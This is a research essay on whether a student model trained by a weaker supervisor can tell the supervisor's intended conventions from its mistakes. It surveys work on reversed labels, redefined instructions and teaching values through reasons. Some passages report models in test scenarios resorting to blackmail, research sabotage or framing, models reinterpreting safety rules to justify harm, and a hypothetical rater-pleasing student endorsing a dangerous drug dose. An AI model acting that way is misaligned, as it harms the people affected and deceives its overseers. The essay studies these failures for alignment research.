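A student learns what its supervisor intends only through the training signal. When a trace or label differs from the student's prediction, the supervisor may have made a mistake or may intend something unusual, and the text can look the same in either case. A student that overrides such examples could therefore discard the supervisor's intent along with its errors.

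Suppose the baker from the earlier example writes training traces that contain "3 dozen = 39 rolls". A strong student would calculate 36, which is right if the baker made a mistake. But if the shop sells rolls by the baker's dozen, which is 13, a student that writes 36 will leave the customer three rolls short.

### How many examples a wish needs

Suppose the student starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that an odd convention like this is intended. Suppose also that a convention the baker intends appears in 90% of the places where it could, and an error appears in 10%. Each appearance then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9.

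| Appearances in a row | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the convention is intended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 729 | 42% |
| 4 | 6,561 | 87% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 98% |

The student can quickly recognize a consistent convention as intended, but if the convention comes up only twice in the whole dataset, the student should still treat it as an error. A convention followed unevenly also looks like noise, because each place where it could have appeared and didn't divides the odds that it's intended by 9. If the baker writes 39 five times and 36 five times, the odds are back at 1 to 1,000. The baker might have a good reason for using both, such as counting 13 to the dozen for rolls but not for eggs, and the student would have to notice that condition.

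The calculation also assumes that errors are occasional slips. A baker who wrongly believes that a dozen is 13 would write 39 for three dozen just as often as one who deliberately sells baker's dozens. If the student starts by assigning the false belief ten times the probability of the deliberate convention, it should still do so after a thousand such examples. Repetition shows that a pattern is systematic, as in the earlier calculation about 7 × 8 = 54, but not that the supervisor wants it.

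### The same problem with values

Suppose a hospice trains an assistant by choosing the better of two replies to patients' relatives. The hospice prefers replies that leave out how long the patient is likely to live, unless the relative asked. If the assistant predicts that people prefer complete answers, it could treat these choices as careless errors. Medical knowledge can't correct that mistake, because the question is what the hospice wants.

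The comparisons are also likely to reflect a wish like this unevenly. Most will not involve life expectancy, and some raters will forget the rule. If one rater in three ignores it, nine relevant comparisons contain six choices that follow the rule and three that break it. With the same probabilities as before, that is no more evidence than three consistent examples, so the student would still classify the rule as a probable mistake.

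### Predicting what the supervisor would say

A student can also fail in the opposite way, by learning to predict its supervisor, errors included. Burns and colleagues discuss this possibility, and such a student is called a *human simulator* in earlier theoretical work. It would follow the hospice's rule about life expectancy. But if the raters never check drug doses, it would also favour a reply with a dangerous dose whenever it expected the raters to like that reply, even if it knew enough to see that the dose was wrong.

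The training loss doesn't penalize a student model for imitating its supervisor, and future models will have had a lot of practice at predicting people. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had no such practice at imitating small models, so the researchers warn that their results may be too optimistic.

The baker's traces show why neither habit is safe.

| Why the traces count 13 to the dozen | Student that predicts the supervisor | Student that trusts its own expectation | What the supervisor wants |
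|---|---|---|---|
| The shop sells baker's dozens | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| The baker is wrong about what "dozen" means | 13 | 12 | 12 |

Each student is right in one row and wrong in the other. A student needs information beyond the number 13 to be right in both.

### Why mathematics hides the problem

In nearly all the maths experiments, the supervisor wants the correct answer, and the researchers score the student against that answer. A student that successfully overrides the supervisor's error therefore also gives the answer the supervisor wanted. A student that tried to work out what its supervisor wanted would get the same score as one that ignored the supervisor and relied on its own knowledge.

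Burns and colleagues' confidence loss, which rewards a student for confidence in its own predictions, has this ambiguity. They hoped the student would learn the supervisor's intent without its mistakes, which is reasonable where a strong student's confident answers are usually true. In the hospice, the same loss could strengthen the student's preference for complete answers, which the hospice is trying to change.

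### What preference data can show

Burns and colleagues' preference task comes closest to testing intent, because the correct label is the response that a person preferred. It was also the task on which their students recovered the least of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling. Passing the labels through a chain of intermediate-sized models helped in chess but not on this task. Even when the researchers combined fine-tuning on the conversations with stopping at the best moment, the students recovered only about 30% to 40% of the gap.

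This supports the argument less than it may seem to. The small supervisor misjudged what people prefer, but it had no unusual goals of its own for the students to override. Low recovery means that the students stayed near the supervisor's level, which suggests that they copied its errors more than that they discarded its goals. They may have had less knowledge of these preferences than of facts, and so less to correct the supervisor with. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the tasks as an open question. The difference may not hold for all preference data, since Yao and colleagues' students, which judged helpfulness and harmlessness, surpassed their supervisors.

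### Reversed labels in a prompt

Older experiments with prompts test more directly whether a model can pick up an unusual rule. The prompt contains film reviews with reversed labels, so favourable ones are marked "negative" and vice versa, and the model has to label a new review. The model's parameters do not change, so it can only pick up the rule from the examples.

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested models on prompts whose example labels were reversed, with 16 examples of each class, and averaged the results over six tasks. It scored answers against the true labels, so a low score meant that the model had followed the reversed ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed labels. Reversing all its usual answers would have given 9.7%. Small models changed their answers much less. The larger models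 had presumably learned stronger associations with the word "positive", yet they overrode those associations more readily.

Later work disputes how much size matters. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) filled the prompt with as many examples as would fit and found that small models also learned reversed labels to some extent. But models of all sizes remained less certain of reversed labels than of normal ones, and adding examples eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models about the reversal helped only when there were few examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters learned reversed labels on some tasks.

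The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) used at most eight. One reversed example lowered accuracy on film reviews by only 5 to 10 points. With eight, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the reversed label about half the time, so it no longer favoured the original label but had not switched to the reversed one. Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot adopt a reversed rule from a prompt, but Kossen and colleagues' results suggest that eight examples may be too few to tell.

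Training also affects how readily a model accepts an odd rule. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with reversed labels, while versions fine-tuned to follow written instructions never did worse than guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further fine-tuning with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow reversed labels, even though that training included no reversed labels. Developers might likewise be able to train students to take unusual supervision more seriously, but the students could then copy more errors.

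None of this shows that large models can recognise intent, because the examples never indicate why the labels are reversed. A model that follows them could be obeying a deliberate reversal or copying a mistake. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) treats the same behaviour as a weakness. In its simplified models, a small network keeps only the most important features of the data, while a large one also covers minor features and is therefore more affected by noisy labels.

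### Unusual instructions

Larger models did worse than smaller ones in some tests where the prompt explicitly asked for something unusual. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models perform worse. One winning entry asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including an oddity such as "prios" for "priors". Small models typically copied the word, but larger ones corrected it more often. Another entry redefines mathematical symbols, for example by setting π to 462, and asks a question that depends on the new value, so a model that uses 3.14 has treated an explicit instruction as an error.

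Similar failures occur in other subjects. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) swapped the names of two Python functions at the top of a program. Large models then preferred code that would normally be right but was now wrong. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) redefined physical constants and units of measurement, and found that larger models made more mistakes and were more confident in them.

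These trends don't always continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the contest's eleven tasks improved again once models were large enough. When the prompt included one worked example, performance no longer declined steadily with size on any task. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), newer models repeated odd sentences more accurately when they reasoned for longer, but results on the other tasks of this kind varied.

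The problem persisted in early 2026. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short logic problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. On problems that redefined an operator or a circuit component, Claude and ChatGPT were right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 71.4%. These percentages correspond to six and five problems out of seven, a difference of one problem, so the ranking means little. The models also failed on different problems. When a prompt defined AB as A + B, Claude followed the definition, while ChatGPT and Gemini used the standard meaning. When a prompt gave a NAND gate the behaviour of an AND gate, ChatGPT accepted the definition and Claude rejected it.

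The results for examples and instructions are compatible if larger models have stronger expectations and also make better use of evidence. One odd request may not outweigh a strong expectation, but 32 consistent examples can, as in the baker calculation. The experiments used different models and tasks, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, some models gave a direct instruction far less weight than a person would.

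### Reasons and examples

Examples may fail to convey intent even when all of them are correct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional situations in which a model could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of their tests.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses to similar situations, after filtering out any in which the assistant misbehaved. This lowered the model's rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and think carefully about the role of AI agents, and deleted the instructions before training. In these responses the assistant still refused to misbehave, but it more often gave ethical reasons. Training on them lowered the rate to about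 3%. The reasons were in the response itself, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning trace. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, training on responses generated with an instruction to cheat, which was then deleted, had passed on a bad tendency in much the same way.

A dataset less similar to the tests worked even better for its size. In it, the assistant advises users on their own ethical dilemmas. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to about 1%, the same as training on 85 million tokens of situations resembling the tests. The advice dataset also gave better results on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. The most important step in preparing it was having Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

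Adding reasons probably helped, but the comparison does not isolate their effect. The extra instructions and the rewriting could also have changed the tone of the responses or made the advice more careful. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot fully explain several of their results. Because they filtered out bad behaviour, the experiment tests whether reasons help a student generalise from good examples, not whether the student can distinguish what a supervisor wants from the supervisor's mistakes.

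Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide a cleaner comparison. They first trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one copy's documents the reason was a liking for affordable things, and in the other's it was a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American political opinions. The values each copy learned from the same examples therefore depended on the reasons it had read.

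The same method reduced misbehaviour in tests like Anthropic's. Training Qwen2.5-32B on explanatory documents and then on examples cut the rate from 68% to 5%. Training on examples with reasoning traces, but without the documents, cut it only to 48%. In another Qwen model, training on reasoning traces alone did about as well as the combined method when there were many more examples. Examples alone can sometimes convey the intent, but developers may need a much larger number of them.

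Li, Wichers and colleagues found that some models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, explaining the values behind each rule reduced this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a strong student already has a good idea of what people want. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code follows the user's instructions. A student that has read about baker's dozens might start with odds of 1 to 10, instead of 1 to 1,000, that a bakery means 13 by "a dozen", and two examples would then raise the odds to about 8 to 1. This prior knowledge helps more with wishes common enough to appear in the pretraining text than with a rule that one hospice has just invented.

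Knowing what the supervisor wants is also different from acting on it. After Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution, the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe. However, the models that remembered the documents best also tended to blackmail less, so they had not merely memorised the text.

A supervisor can also state its wishes directly. Suppose the baker would write "we count 13 to the dozen" 90% of the time if that were the shop's practice and 0.01% of the time otherwise. That sentence has a likelihood ratio of 9,000, which makes it stronger evidence than four consistent examples combined. But the tests with redefined symbols show that models do not always give such statements their full weight. A supervisor also can't list every wish in advance, and may not notice that one is unusual until the student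 gets it wrong.

The student could also ask the supervisor what it meant. One of Thota and colleagues' problems uses a value of one half in a kind of logic that normally allows only 0 and 1. Claude asked for clarification, while Gemini assumed a different kind of logic and answered. Ordinary fine-tuning gives a student no chance to ask, but developers could look for patterns in the training data that contradict the student's confident predictions and ask the supervisor about them. If a hundred traces all treated a dozen as 13, the developers would need to ask only once.

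Asking a weak supervisor what it wants is promising because it often knows that better than it knows how to do the task. A baker who is bad at multiplication still knows how many rolls the shop puts in a dozen. This advantage shrinks when the supervisor's wishes depend on consequences it does not understand, as they might for the owner of a million lines of unfamiliar code.

### An experiment to separate the cases

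A direct test would include errors and deliberate oddities in the same training data at the same rate. For example, researchers could write word problems in which "a dozen" always means 13 and "a score", normally 20, always means 21. In half the training runs, the supervisor would intend the new meaning of "a dozen" and use the wrong value for "a score" by mistake. In the other half, the roles would be reversed. The researchers would check that the student assigns both numbers about the same probability before training, since less probable tokens produce larger updates.

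The researchers would then vary what else the student can learn about the supervisor:

- traces alone
- traces and a document that states the supervisor's wish
- traces that give a reason for the wish
- traces and the chance to ask the supervisor questions

They would repeat each version with students of several sizes from one model family, and with each oddity appearing in 10%, 50% or 90% of the places where it could appear. On new problems, they would measure how often the student follows the wish and how often it copies the mistake. If the student has only the traces, the two rates should be equal on average, because the traces don't show which oddity is the wish and which is the mistake.

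The other versions would test the argument by measuring how often students follow the supervisor's wish and how often they copy its mistake. If larger students simply rely more on their own answers, both rates should fall as size increases, even when a document states the wish. If they learn to predict the supervisor, both should stay high. If they can use information about intent, they should follow the wish more often than they copy the mistake, and the gap should grow with size. Researchers would have to report the two rates separately, because scoring final answers against the usual meanings of the words would favor students that rely on their own answers.

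A second version should use preferences, with the hospice's rule as the wish and a bias toward longer replies as the mistake. Researchers should test the students at several points during training, because a student might discard both the rule and the length bias at first but copy both by the end.
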